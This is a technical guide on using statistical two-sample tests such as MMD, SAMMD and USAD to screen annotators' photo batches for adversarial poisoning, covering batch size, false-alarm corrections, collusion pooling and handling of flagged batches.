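USAD's advantage over SAMMD depends on the size of the changes. At 8 levels, the limit in many of the poisoning experiments, SAMMD detected at least 94.8% of batches for every attack on both collections, so USAD had little room to do better. At 2 levels on ImageNet, SAMMD detected 8% to 31% of batches, and USAD detected 31% to nearly 100%. USAD's lead was also large when only part of the batch was adversarial.

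The most useful result for a provider comes from the experiment with mismatched networks. When Zhou and colleagues computed changes of up to 4 levels on two wide residual networks or a Swin Transformer, SAMMD with ResNet-18 features detected between 19% and 79% of the batches, depending on the attack and the network. USAD detected every batch, as did PCD alone, and VD detected at least 99% in every case.

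A gap of ten points between these numbers wouldn't be convincing, because SAMMD's detection rate for PGD on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 was 83% in one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments and 56% in another with the same bound and batch size. USAD's advantage is usually much larger than that difference when the changes are small or the networks differ.

Each statistic misses batches that the other detects, which is the main reason to combine them. On a vision transformer, another type of image network, VD detected only 53% to 81% of FGSM batches, while PCD and USAD detected all of them. PCD did worse than VD on an attack that limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. At the tightest limit, PCD detected 23% of batches and VD detected 98%.

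USAD can also miss an attack that shifts the features without changing their spread or their reaction to noise, as with the values 6, 7, 8 and 9 above. Adding MMD as a third statistic would cover this case, but doing so weakened the test against the attacks that Zhou and colleagues tried. For PGD with a bound of one level, the detection rate fell from 77% to 61%. With two levels it fell from 78% to 70%, and with three or more it stayed at 100%.

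### Other recent tests

Some newer versions of MMD combine several kernels instead of relying on one. Zhou and colleagues tested three of them, MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL. With changes computed on a wide residual network and features from a ResNet-18, MMDAgg detected between 25% and 81% of batches, MMD-FUSE between 63% and 99%, and MMD-DUAL between 76% and nearly 100%, compared with 19% to 77% for SAMMD. These results may understate what the three tests can do, because Zhou and colleagues limited each one to two kernels to match the two statistics in USAD. The tests were not designed specifically for adversarial examples, so they are a sensible second check for differences that USAD doesn't measure.

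The maximum variance discrepancy is closely related to VD, but it compares everything about how two sets of features vary, while VD compares only the total amount of variation. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, VD detected 96% of FGSM batches and the maximum variance discrepancy detected 52%, though VD's lead was only two points for C&W. With 50 images, a single number is easier to estimate accurately than a full description of the variation.

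Shuhai Zhang and colleagues proposed the expected perturbation score in 2023. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, which can therefore indicate the direction an image would have to change to look more natural. The method adds noise of different strengths to an image, records this direction each time, and averages the results. It then uses MMD to compare the average with those of natural images.

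The DDAD paper groups this method with SAMMD as a statistical test, while Zhou and colleagues treat it as a detector for single images and leave it out of their comparison. The second description fits a provider's needs better. Like other detectors for single images, the method sets no explicit limit on false alarms, so it can't replace a batch test, but it could help find the altered photographs in a batch that a test has flagged. Its diffusion model must also be trained on natural images similar to those being screened. With a model trained on everyday photographs, the method might treat unaltered photographs of factory halls as unusual.

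DDAD uses a tuned SAMMD kernel to screen batches of inputs to a trained classifier. Batches that look clean go straight to the classifier, while suspicious ones first pass through a denoiser, a network trained to remove adversarial changes. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues object to discarding suspicious batches because these may also contain clean images, which are valuable where data are scarce. A provider with few photographs of blocked exits has the same concern, but denoised images may differ from natural ones in other ways, and training on them could cause new problems.

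### Whether screening improves the finished model

None of these studies trained a model on data that had passed the test. Grosse and colleagues deal with attacks on a finished model, as does DDAD. Gao and colleagues describe the factory scenario, but their experiments stop at measuring the detection rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest vetting training data but don't try it.

The DDAD paper offers a theoretical reason to compare distributions. For a classifier that chooses between two classes, it proves that

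error on adversarial images ≤ error on natural images + d,

where d measures how far apart the two distributions are. If a classifier gets 5% of natural images wrong and d is 0.1, it can get at most 15% of the adversarial ones wrong. An attacker who makes adversarial images harder to distinguish from natural ones therefore also limits the damage they can do. However, the result applies to a classifier that already exists. It sets no limit on how much worse a new classifier becomes after training on those images. The distance d is also different from MMD, and Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues note that it is hard to estimate from samples.

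These experiments also differ from the provider's problem because the researchers tested adversarial examples designed to fool a finished classifier, and Zhou and colleagues specifically aimed to detect those that succeed. An annotator's altered photographs might harm training without fooling the provider's extractor. The tests would probably respond to Fowl and colleagues' poison, which is made in much the same way as these adversarial examples. It is less clear whether they would respond to unlearnable examples, whose patterns often point towards the correct label.

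A fairly simple experiment could close this gap. Researchers could divide CIFAR-10 among 50 simulated annotators, poison the contributions of a few, screen every batch, and train one model on everything and another on the batches that passed. The experiment would be more informative if the poison were concentrated in one class, since poison spread across all classes lowers overall accuracy so little at these shares.

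### Which test to use

USAD is the best choice for most providers because it needs no adversarial images and it worked when the attacker used an unfamiliar network. If computing PCD is impractical, VD alone is a reasonable substitute. SAMMD is a better fit for a provider that has large batches and can produce realistic adversarial examples for tuning. A provider worried about other kinds of tampering could run an MMD test with several kernels alongside USAD, as long as the two tests share one limit on false alarms.

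Computing time should rarely determine which test a provider chooses, because the provider tests each batch only once. USAD takes less than a second per batch, so it could screen 50 annotators in under a minute. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, reducing the number of noisy copies from 200 to 100 cut PCD's running time by about 40% without lowering its detection rate.

All the tests in the table need natural images for comparison. The times are for comparing 50 images with 50 others and exclude training an extractor and tuning a kernel.

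| Test | What else the provider needs | Cost | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel on pixels | Nothing | Very low | Handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data; failed on CIFAR-10 |
| SAMMD | An extractor; adversarial images for tuning, or part of the batch | 0.02 to 0.10 seconds; tuning takes several seconds more | CIFAR-10, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
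| MMD with several kernels | A set of kernels | 0.04 to 0.07 seconds | CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
| VD alone | An extractor | About 0.02 seconds | CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
| USAD | An extractor; extra trusted images to estimate how VD and PCD vary | 0.13 to 0.77 seconds | CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
| Expected perturbation score | A diffusion model suited to the kind of image | Several runs of the diffusion model for each image | Single images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |

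## Set the batch size and the alarm threshold

Once a provider has chosen a test, it has to decide how many photographs to test at a time and how low a p-value must be to raise an alarm. Larger batches make contamination easier to detect. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, which add up quickly across hundreds of annotators, but more colluders go undetected.

### Detection improves with batch size

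Zhou and colleagues ran an MMD test on classifier features with batches of only adversarial images. It detected 59.30% of batches of 20 images, 78.21% of batches of 50 and 91.43% of batches of 100. They also compared several tests on smaller batches of CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
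| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| PCD alone | 48.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Good results on tiny batches matter most for a system that screens live queries. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), the paper that introduced DDAD, warns that the method becomes unstable when batches are too small and suggests adjusting batch size to how fast data arrive. A provider that is still collecting training data can usually wait for a few hundred photographs, but an annotator who alters only some of them is a harder problem.

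### Detection falls when only part of a batch is adversarial

Zhou and colleagues mixed natural images into batches of 50. The table shows how often each test flagged the mixture. The last column is for batches of only natural images, so its figures are false alarm rates.

| Test | 100% adversarial | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 82.8% | 62.0% | 34.4% | 19.6% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
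| PCD alone | 99.6% | 95.2% | 35.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| MMD-DUAL | 100% | 99.0% | 80.6% | 27.4% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 77.8% | 6.0% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 35.0% | 3.8% |

SAMMD flagged hardly more batches when ten of the 50 images were adversarial than when all were natural. Gao and colleagues had found that SAMMD performed much better than six older tests on mixtures of adversarial and natural images, but they used sets of 500 images.

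VD alone did much better than USAD at a share of 20%. USAD also includes PCD, which adds little but noise at that share. This isn't a reason to abandon USAD, because the comparison covers only one attack on one network, and VD did badly in some of the experiments in the previous section. A provider that is mainly worried about low shares of poison could run both VD and USAD, as long as it counts them as two tests.

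### Why the batch has to grow as 1/π²

Let P be the distribution of natural photographs, A the distribution of adversarial ones, and π the contamination share. The annotator's photographs then come from the mixture

Q = (1 − π)P + πA.

Statisticians call this a Huber model. *Data Distribution Valuation* (2024) uses it to describe data vendors whose data differ from what the buyer wants.

For any function, the average on Q is (1 − π) times its average on P plus π times its average on A. It therefore differs from the average on P by π times the difference between A and P. This holds for every function in the family, so it also holds for the largest difference, which is the MMD:

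MMD(P, Q) = π · MMD(P, A), and MMD²(P, Q) = π² · MMD²(P, A).

At a share of 10%, the squared MMD is only 1% of what it would be for a fully adversarial batch. Because chance variation is roughly proportional to 1/m + 1/n, for m reference photographs and n in the batch, the provider needs a hundred times as many photographs in both sets to reduce it to 1% as well. In general,

batch size needed ≈ (batch size needed at 100%) / π².

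If 50 photographs are enough when the whole batch is adversarial, the provider needs 200 when 50% of the batch is adversarial, 1,250 at 20% and 5,000 at 10%.

The batch does not have to grow as 1/π⁴, despite the √n in the previous section's formula for the detection rate, because σ in that formula also shrinks roughly in proportion to π when the two distributions are close.

SAMMD's results fit the rule fairly well. A batch of 50 images, 80% of them adversarial, should be about as easy to detect as a batch of 0.8² × 50 = 32 fully adversarial images. Interpolating in the first table gives a detection rate of about 67%, and the measured rate was 62%. At a share of 60%, the equivalent is 18 images, which gives about 45%, compared with a measured 34%. The rule slightly overestimates detection here, but it is much closer than assuming that only the number of adversarial images matters, which would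 predict 65% for the 30 adversarial images in the second batch.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The reference set grows along with the batch.
- The photographs are independent, so a burst of near-duplicates counts as little more than one.
- The adversarial changes are equally strong at every share.
- The rest of the batch comes from the same distribution as the reference set.

The last assumption becomes harder to satisfy as batches grow. A test with enough photographs to detect 10% contamination will also detect a difference of the same size that has an innocent cause, such as a slightly different camera.

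VD follows a similar rule, with one helpful complication. The spread of a mixture is

V(Q) = (1 − π)V(P) + πV(A) + π(1 − π) · MMD²(P, A).

The last term is the extra spread from having two groups in one batch. In the earlier example, VD could not distinguish the two sets of four values because both had a spread of 0.646, although their MMD² was 0.598. If these sample figures were the true ones, a half-and-half mixture would have a spread of 0.646 + 0.25 × 0.598 = 0.796, and VD could detect the increase. But if adversarial features are less spread out than natural ones, the extra term offsets their lower spread and can hide the difference.

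### The reference set has to grow too

Zhou and colleagues also tested much smaller shares in batches of up to 1,000 images. They allowed changes of up to 8 levels and always used 100 reference images. USAD flagged the following percentages of batches:

| Share adversarial | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
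| 5% | 15.0% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

USAD was far ahead of the other tests. At a share of 10% with 1,000 images, MMD-DUAL flagged 57.8% of batches and SAMMD 5.6%.

At a share of 5%, making the batch twenty times as large raised USAD's detection rate only from 15% to 40%. The small reference set is the reason. What counts is the effective sample size,

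N = mn / (m + n).

With 100 reference images, N is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it stays below 100 however large the batch is. Zhou and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of a miss that shrinks exponentially as Nπ² grows, and their measurements fit it. Sorting the table's results by Nπ² also puts them almost exactly in order of detection rate. USAD detected 40% of batches at Nπ² = 0.23, 65% at 0.33, 84% at 0.5 and 96% at 0.91.

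A provider can use this to predict results for other sizes. With 400 photographs each in the batch and the reference set, N is 200. At a share of 5%, Nπ² is 0.5, so USAD should detect about 84% of batches, more than twice as many as with a batch of 1,000 and a reference set of 100. Taking 300 more trusted photographs is likely to be easier than getting hundreds more from every annotator.

The strength of the changes matters as much as the share. USAD's results for 4 and 8 levels suggest that halving the perturbation bound makes the required N roughly six times as large. A provider should therefore state the strength of change whenever it gives a detectable share.

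### Two hundred annotators, five of them colluding

Suppose that 200 annotators each submit 100 photographs. Five are colluding and have altered everything. The provider runs the MMD test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the detection rate is 91%. On average it flags

195 × 0.05 = 9.75 honest annotators and 5 × 0.91 = 4.55 colluding ones.

Only about a third of the flags are correct (4.55 out of 14.3), even though the test works as designed. The 5% of honest annotators who are wrongly flagged outnumber all the colluders. With only one colluder among the 200, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

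This calculation also assumes that honest batches match the reference set. If a few honest annotators use unusual cameras, a smaller proportion of flags will be correct.

### The Bonferroni correction

The provider can avoid most false alarms by using a stricter threshold for each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm rate it wants for the whole group by the number of tests. For 200 tests and an overall rate of 5%, the threshold is

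0.05 / 200 = 0.00025.

The probability of flagging even one honest annotator is then at most 5%. Without the correction, at least one false alarm is almost certain. The 5% limit holds even if the tests depend on each other, as they do when the provider compares every batch with the same reference set.

A stricter threshold lowers the detection rate. If the test statistic is roughly normally distributed, with the same spread for clean and contaminated batches, a test that detects 91% of contaminated batches at a threshold of 0.05 would detect only about 31% at 0.00025. The provider would catch one or two of the five colluders instead of four or five. Real MMD statistics are skewed, so the drop could be larger.

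Larger batches can make up for this. In the bound by Zhou and colleagues, the effective sample size required is proportional to

log(1/α) + log(1/β),

where α is the threshold and β the acceptable probability of a miss. With β = 0.09, the sum is 5.4 for α = 0.05 and 10.7 for α = 0.00025. Doubling the batch and the reference set should therefore be roughly enough to restore the original detection rate, even though the threshold is 200 times stricter.

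### The Benjamini-Hochberg correction

A provider that only wants to know whom to investigate can tolerate some false alarms, as long as most of its flags are right. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of flags that are false, called the false discovery rate. The provider chooses a limit q, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the k-th one with

k × q / (number of tests).

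It finds the largest k for which the p-value is no larger than this limit, then flags the k annotators with the smallest p-values.

Here are the six smallest p-values from an invented run with 200 annotators. The fifth colluder, with a p-value of 0.02, is not among them.

| Rank | p-value | Annotator | Limit for q = 5% | Limit for q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | Colluding | 0.00025 | 0.001 |
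| 2 | 0.0004 | Colluding | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | Colluding | 0.00075 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.003 | Colluding | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.004 | Honest | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.009 | Honest | 0.0015 | 0.006 |

Bonferroni flags only the annotator in the top row. Benjamini-Hochberg flags three annotators at q = 5%, all colluding, and five at q = 20%, one of them honest.

Under the same normal approximation as before, the average results for 195 honest and 5 colluding annotators would be roughly as follows:

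| Rule | Honest annotators flagged | Colluders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5% for every test | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 20% | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 5% | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Bonferroni, 5% overall | 0.05 | 1.6 |

If a flag only starts an investigation, q = 20% is a reasonable choice. It catches twice as many colluders as Bonferroni and leads to fewer than one unnecessary investigation on average. If a flag has serious consequences for the annotator, Bonferroni is safer.

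Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Testing every annotator against the same reference set makes the tests dependent. The provider can reduce this dependence by drawing a different random sample from a large trusted collection for each annotator.

### How many shuffles a strict threshold needs

With R shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1). A Bonferroni correction for 200 annotators lowers a 5% threshold to 0.00025, so the provider needs at least 3,999 shuffles to flag anything. The 100 shuffles that Zhou and colleagues used are enough for the 5% threshold, but too few to flag any batch after the correction.

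With 3,999 shuffles, the provider flags a batch only if the real grouping gives a higher value than every shuffle. With 19,999, the provider still flags the batch if up to four shuffles match or exceed the real value, so the result depends less on which shuffles happen to be drawn. The extra shuffles take little compute.

Software that leaves out the added 1 in the p-value formula becomes dangerous here. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that published genomic studies often made this mistake. It understates p-values by about 1/R, which is usually small but can have serious consequences when there are many tests. The reason, explained in *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014), is that a p-value without the added 1 can be exactly zero, which passes any threshold.

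Suppose a provider runs 99 shuffles and leaves out the added 1 when computing the p-value. A clean batch then has a 1% chance of scoring higher than all 99 shuffles and getting a p-value of zero. Among 195 honest annotators, this will happen about twice, and the probability of at least one false alarm is about 86% instead of the intended 5%. Gao and colleagues' published SAMMD procedure leaves out the 1, so a provider that uses it to test many annotators should add the 1.

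The number of tests includes every test that could raise an alarm. A provider that tests 200 annotators in three risk categories with two feature extractors runs 1,200 tests. The Bonferroni threshold is then about 0.00004, and each test needs at least 23,999 shuffles to be able to reach it.

Testing by category can still be worthwhile. Suppose an annotator alters 20 of 200 photographs, all of them among the 40 that show high risk. The altered photographs make up 10% of the batch but 50% of the category. With equally large reference sets, nπ² is 200 × 0.1² = 2 for the batch and 40 × 0.5² = 10 for the category. Testing by category therefore gives five times as much evidence of the kind of poisoning that does the most damage. This gain is much larger than the loss from correcting for three tests instead of one.

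### Testing the same annotator again and again

At a threshold of 5%, an honest annotator who submits one batch a month has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. Across 195 honest annotators, the provider would raise about 117 false alarms a year.

If the number of batches is known in advance, the provider can divide the annotator's 5% equally among them, which gives a threshold of about 0.4% for each of 12 batches. If the work has no fixed end, it can use a series of thresholds that add up to 5%. For the k-th batch, one such threshold is

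0.05 / (k(k + 1)),

or 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, but the test becomes very strict for long-serving annotators, and someone may start colluding after months of honest work. Starting a new 5% budget each year avoids this, at the cost of more false alarms over a long career.

These schemes judge each batch separately, so they can miss an annotator whose batches are all slightly suspicious. Fisher's method combines the p-values of k batches into the statistic

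−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ),

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Suppose that four monthly batches give p-values of 0.08, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.15. None of them is below 5%, but the statistic is 18.9 and the combined p-value is about 0.015. The method requires independent p-values, so the provider needs new reference photographs each month.

The provider can also pool the photographs from several months into one batch. This helps most against an annotator who alters a small share every month, because the share stays the same while the batch grows. Pooling works poorly against an annotator who has just started. If an annotator alters 40% of the photographs for three months after nine honest months, the share for the year is only 10%. To cover both cases, the provider can test the latest batch alone and the last few months together, giving each test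 half of the false-alarm budget.

Retesting is useful after a flag. If the provider tests new batches from the roughly 14 annotators flagged in the example above, again at 5%, about 0.5 honest annotators and 4.1 colluders will fail both tests, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining flags will be correct. This needs only 14 extra batches instead of 200, but it also needs new reference photographs, and it doesn't help an honest annotator whose camera caused the first flag. A colluder who learns about the flag can submit clean photographs the second time, so the provider should retest with photographs it already had but left out of the first test.

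### Pooling annotators who may be acting together

Spreading the same number of altered photographs over more annotators makes each batch harder to flag. If the provider suspects that some annotators are working together, it can test their photographs as a single batch. *Data Distribution Valuation* points out that a mixture of Huber models is itself a Huber model, so the formula for Q still applies. The combined batch's contamination share is the average of the annotators' shares, weighted by how many photographs each supplied.

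If four annotators have each altered 5% of their 100 photographs by up to 8 levels, USAD with 100 reference photographs would flag each annotator only about 27% of the time. Pooling their 400 photographs and comparing them with 400 reference photographs gives Nπ² = 0.5, so USAD should flag the pool about 84% of the time.

Pooling the wrong people weakens the test. Suppose the pool has K members with equally large batches, and k of them collude. The pool is K times as large as one batch, but its contamination share is only k/K of a colluder's own share. The evidence therefore changes by a factor of

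K × (k/K)² = k²/K.

Pooling helps only if k is larger than √K. If two of the four annotators above were honest, the factor would be 1, and the pool would be no easier to flag than one colluder alone. A pool of nine helps only if more than three of its annotators are colluding.

This calculation assumes that the colluders' changes shift the features in similar directions, which is likely if the competitor computed all the changes on one surrogate model. If the directions differ, the shifts can partly cancel in the average.

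The provider has to choose the groups without looking at the test results, for example by putting together annotators who share an agency or payment account, or who registered on the same day. If it pooled the annotators with the lowest p-values and tested the same photographs again, it would get an alarm even if everybody were honest. Each group counts as another test in the correction for multiple testing. An alarm doesn't show which members of the group are responsible, so the provider then has to test them individually on photographs it hasn't used before.

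### Choose the batch size and threshold together

The provider can work backwards from the smallest contamination it cares about:

1. Choose the smallest share that would do real harm, along with the weakest changes it wants to detect. It should do this for each category, since a share that hardly affects overall accuracy can ruin a rare category.
2. Count the tests it will run, including those for categories, extractors, groups and later batches, and choose a correction. This gives the threshold α and the number of shuffles.
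3. Find a measured detection rate to start from. The best source is an experiment in which the provider mixes adversarial versions of trusted photographs into clean batches and runs its own test on them.
4. Multiply the batch and the reference set in that experiment by (π₀/π)², where π₀ is the share in the experiment and π is the smallest share that matters.
5. Multiply both again by the ratio of log(1/α) + log(1/β) at the new threshold to its value in the experiment.
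6. Run the test on pairs of clean sets from different sites, and check that it flags about 5% of them at a threshold of 5%.

Suppose the provider starts from USAD's 84% detection rate for a 10% share, changes of up to 8 levels, and 100 photographs in each set. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 annotators, step 5 multiplies the set sizes by 2.1, so the provider needs about 210 photographs from each annotator and 210 in the reference set. It needs about 840 of each to detect a 5% share, and roughly 1,260 of each to detect a 10% share with changes of only 4 levels.

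If annotators can't supply that many, the provider can wait for more batches, enlarge the reference set, or use Benjamini-Hochberg instead of Bonferroni. Otherwise it can reliably detect only larger shares. With 100 photographs in each set and the Bonferroni threshold, the smallest share it could detect 84% of the time is about 14%, or 14 altered photographs per annotator.

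## Decide what to do with a flagged batch

A flag means that a batch differs from the reference set by more than chance would usually explain. It doesn't show why. Until the provider knows more, it should keep the batch out of training but shouldn't delete the photographs or confront the annotator.

### Honest reasons for an alarm

No reference set covers every kind of photo that honest annotators take. One annotator's phone may sharpen edges, and another annotator may send pictures through an app that compresses them. The night shift works under yellow lamps. A badly run site has more blocked exits than the sites in the reference set, and a new warehouse may be missing from the set.

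Researchers in medical imaging treat such differences as normal. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert et al. (2023) count X-rays from another collection as a shift. They also count microscope images from 10 of the 51 runs that produced a single collection.

A detector can flag a harmless difference, even within a standard data set. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods for detecting shifts in data. Their tests flagged a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which they traced to the digit 6 and judged harmless.

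### How often honest differences trigger the tests

The most useful measurements come from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of about 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 models. The pictures are natural, and the researchers who collected them tried to match the original dataset, so the shift from the original data is mild.

Zhou and colleagues ran the two components of USAD, PCD and VD, on CIFAR-10.1 batches of 50 images, with 100 reference images and a 5% threshold. PCD flagged 7.77% of the batches and VD flagged 9.75%. Both detected every batch of adversarial images with changes of up to 4 brightness levels.

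Larger batches make it much easier to detect a difference that has an innocent cause. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) compared 1,031 images from CIFAR-10.1 with the same number from CIFAR-10. Their tuned MMD test, which uses a neural network to extract features, found a difference in 74.4% of runs. The two results come from different tests, so batch size may not explain the whole gap.

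The size of the difference helps separate the two cases. When Zhou and colleagues raised the threshold until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches triggered an alarm, PCD still detected 99.57% of the adversarial batches and VD 99.93%. But the adversarial batches contained no natural images, and another camera could easily change the features more than CIFAR-10.1 does. A batch with a few altered photographs may therefore differ less from the reference set than a batch of unaltered photographs taken in a dark warehouse.

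### Allow for a tolerable difference

A provider could copy this approach by having its staff photograph several sites with several devices, then choosing a threshold that flags few of these honest batches. The number of sites matters more than the number of batches, because even a hundred random samples from one warehouse represent only that warehouse.

*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) offers a more formal method called closeness testing. An ordinary two-sample test checks whether P = Q, while a closeness test checks whether the distance between them exceeds a tolerance τ. The provider can set τ using a pair of datasets it knows to be honest, such as staff photographs from two sites.

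The usual permutation test doesn't work here. Shuffling assumes that photographs from the two sets are interchangeable, and they aren't if the sets may differ by up to τ. The closeness test instead uses a formula for how the estimated distance varies by chance. With equal sets of m independent photographs and a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags the batch if

estimated distance > τ + 1.645 · σ / √m,

where σ measures the chance variation. The formula is an approximation that improves as m grows.

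For a kernel that gives identical items a score of 1, the distance is

NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − s(P) − s(Q)),

where s is the average similarity between two items from the same distribution. Two pairs of distributions can have the same MMD although one pair is easier to tell apart in a small sample. In the paper's experiments, the easier pairs were the more tightly clustered ones. They have higher values of s, so dividing by the smaller denominator gives them a larger distance. For the earlier sets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, 7, 8, 9, the estimate is 0.598 / (4 − 0.354 − 0.354) = 0.18.

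MMD grows in proportion to the share of adversarial photographs in a batch. If the provider tolerates an MMD up to a tenth of the value for a fully adversarial batch, it will also accept batches in which a tenth of the photographs are adversarial. Testing more photographs won't prevent this. It is better to find out what caused an alarm and extend the reference set than to keep raising the tolerance.

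### Follow up an alarm

The provider can start with the cheapest checks and stop when it has a good explanation.

**Repeating the test on fresh photographs** separates bad luck from a lasting difference. The retest needs photographs that weren't used in the first test, with only one from each burst. A batch with a mild shift like CIFAR-10.1 will usually pass the second time, while a batch from a very different camera will fail every time. Passing doesn't clear the annotator, because if the test detects a certain level of contamination only 40% of the time, a colluder at that level has a 60% chance of passing the repeat.

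The provider can **repeat the test within each category**, for example by comparing high-risk photographs only with other high-risk photographs. If the alarm disappears, the mix of categories probably caused it. If one category still triggers the alarm, the provider should take it seriously, because poison does the most damage when an attacker concentrates it. An innocent cause is still possible, since the MNIST alarm also came from one category, and all the blocked exits at a site may be in the same dark corridor. A category with only ten photographs may pass because ten are too few for the test to detect poison.

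**The provider can compare the batch with other annotators' work.** Photographs by other people at the same site, or with the same model of phone, can show whether the difference comes from the place, the device or the person. If everyone's photographs from the warehouse differ from the reference set in the same way, and the flagged annotator's photographs from another site look normal, the warehouse is the likely cause. This comparison fails if the colleagues are also colluding, so the provider should prefer photographs by people a different agency recruited. It also fails if the annotator was honest at one site and began colluding at the next.

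A staff member can build a **matched reference set** by visiting the warehouse with the same phone model, settings and app, and photographing similar scenes at a similar time of day. This is the strongest check because it rules out most innocent explanations at once. An alarm that persists is much more suspicious, although a filter the annotator switched on could still explain it.

With a small matched set, screening can miss poison that makes up a small share of the batch. For 50 matched photographs and a batch of 200, the effective sample size is 40. At that size, the USAD results in the previous section suggest a detection rate of 84% when about 11% of the batch is adversarial and the changes reach 8 levels, and a lower rate when the share is smaller or the changes are fainter.

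The provider can inspect individual photographs by asking for the original camera files and comparing them with the submitted versions. Differences that compression or cropping can't explain are better evidence of tampering than any p-value. A match is weaker evidence that a photograph is unaltered, because someone could have altered both files.

### Look for the altered photographs

A batch test compares two collections, so its result doesn't apply to each item. A batch of 200 photographs can fail because 40 changed a lot or all 200 changed a little. Rabanser and colleagues tried to find the responsible items by looking for those whose removal would raise the p-value most, but the results were unremarkable.

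A more useful approach is to train a second classifier to tell the flagged batch from the reference set. The provider trains it on half of each and tests it on the other halves. If it identifies the source of the photographs clearly more often than chance, the ones it most confidently assigns to the batch should show how the batch differs. A person looking at them may see at once, for example, that they all show the same yellow lamps.

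Rabanser and colleagues also suggest having someone label these photographs correctly and checking how well an existing model classifies them. Poor accuracy is a sign that the shift could do harm. This works for a company that wants to know whether its finished model still performs well, but it can mislead a provider that is choosing training data. A classifier trained on trusted photographs may fail on both adversarial examples and natural photographs of an unfamiliar warehouse. The provider should keep the natural photographs, because they contain what the model still has to learn.

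USAD's statistics offer another way to rank items. Zhou and colleagues show that VD and PCD are both sums of one contribution per photograph, so a provider could inspect the photographs with the largest contributions first. They give no guarantee for this ranking, and it can fail. For example, if the trusted reference set is 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the batch is 2, 3, 8 and 9, with 8 and 9 altered, the contributions to VD are 0.0079 for 2 and 9, and 0.0076 for 3 and 8. The ranking is useless here because VD scores each item only by its similarity to the rest of the batch, and the natural and altered pairs mirror each other. PCD avoids this problem because its contributions also depend on similarity to the reference set.

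Detectors for single images can help at this stage too. They raise too many false alarms when a provider uses them on everything, but a flag is much more likely to be correct in a batch that has already failed several tests. If 40 of the batch's 200 photographs are adversarial, a detector that catches 80% of them and has a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 32 adversarial photographs and about 8 natural ones. However, if none are adversarial, the same detector will still flag about 10, and somebody who expects tampering may take those flags as confirmation.

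### Discard, quarantine, recollect or clean

| Choice | Natural photographs in the batch | Main drawback | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | Lost | May leave a gap in a rare category or site | Other annotators supply many similar photographs |
| Quarantine | Kept, but unused for now | Delay | While the provider investigates |
| Recollect | Replaced | Costs more, and may trigger the same alarm | The scenes matter and are still accessible |
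| Clean | Kept in changed form | Cleaning may remove useful detail | After a successful trial on the provider's own data |

Quarantine should be the default because the provider can reverse it. When a batch contains only common categories, the final choice matters less, because deleting a modest share of poison spread over all classes recovers little accuracy. When a batch supplies most of a rare category, keeping poisoned photographs and deleting clean ones are both harmful, so collecting new photographs from several people is safer than keeping or deleting the flagged ones.

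Discarding every flagged batch would gradually limit the training data to scenes that resemble the reference set. That would be bad for the client, whose factory won't always look like those scenes. Liu, Xu and colleagues note that existing CIFAR-10 models are substantially less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, so even a mild shift that nobody planted can expose a weakness that more varied training data might fix.

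### Cleaning with a denoiser

DDAD, the method that screens batches with a tuned MMD kernel, keeps suspicious batches and passes them through a denoiser. To train the denoiser, Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues take adversarial images, add random noise, and have a network produce a cleaned version. The network learns to minimise

MMD² between clean and denoised images + 0.01 × classification loss.

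The first part makes the denoised images resemble natural ones as a group, and the second helps a fixed classifier label each one correctly. The experiments used batches of 100 images.

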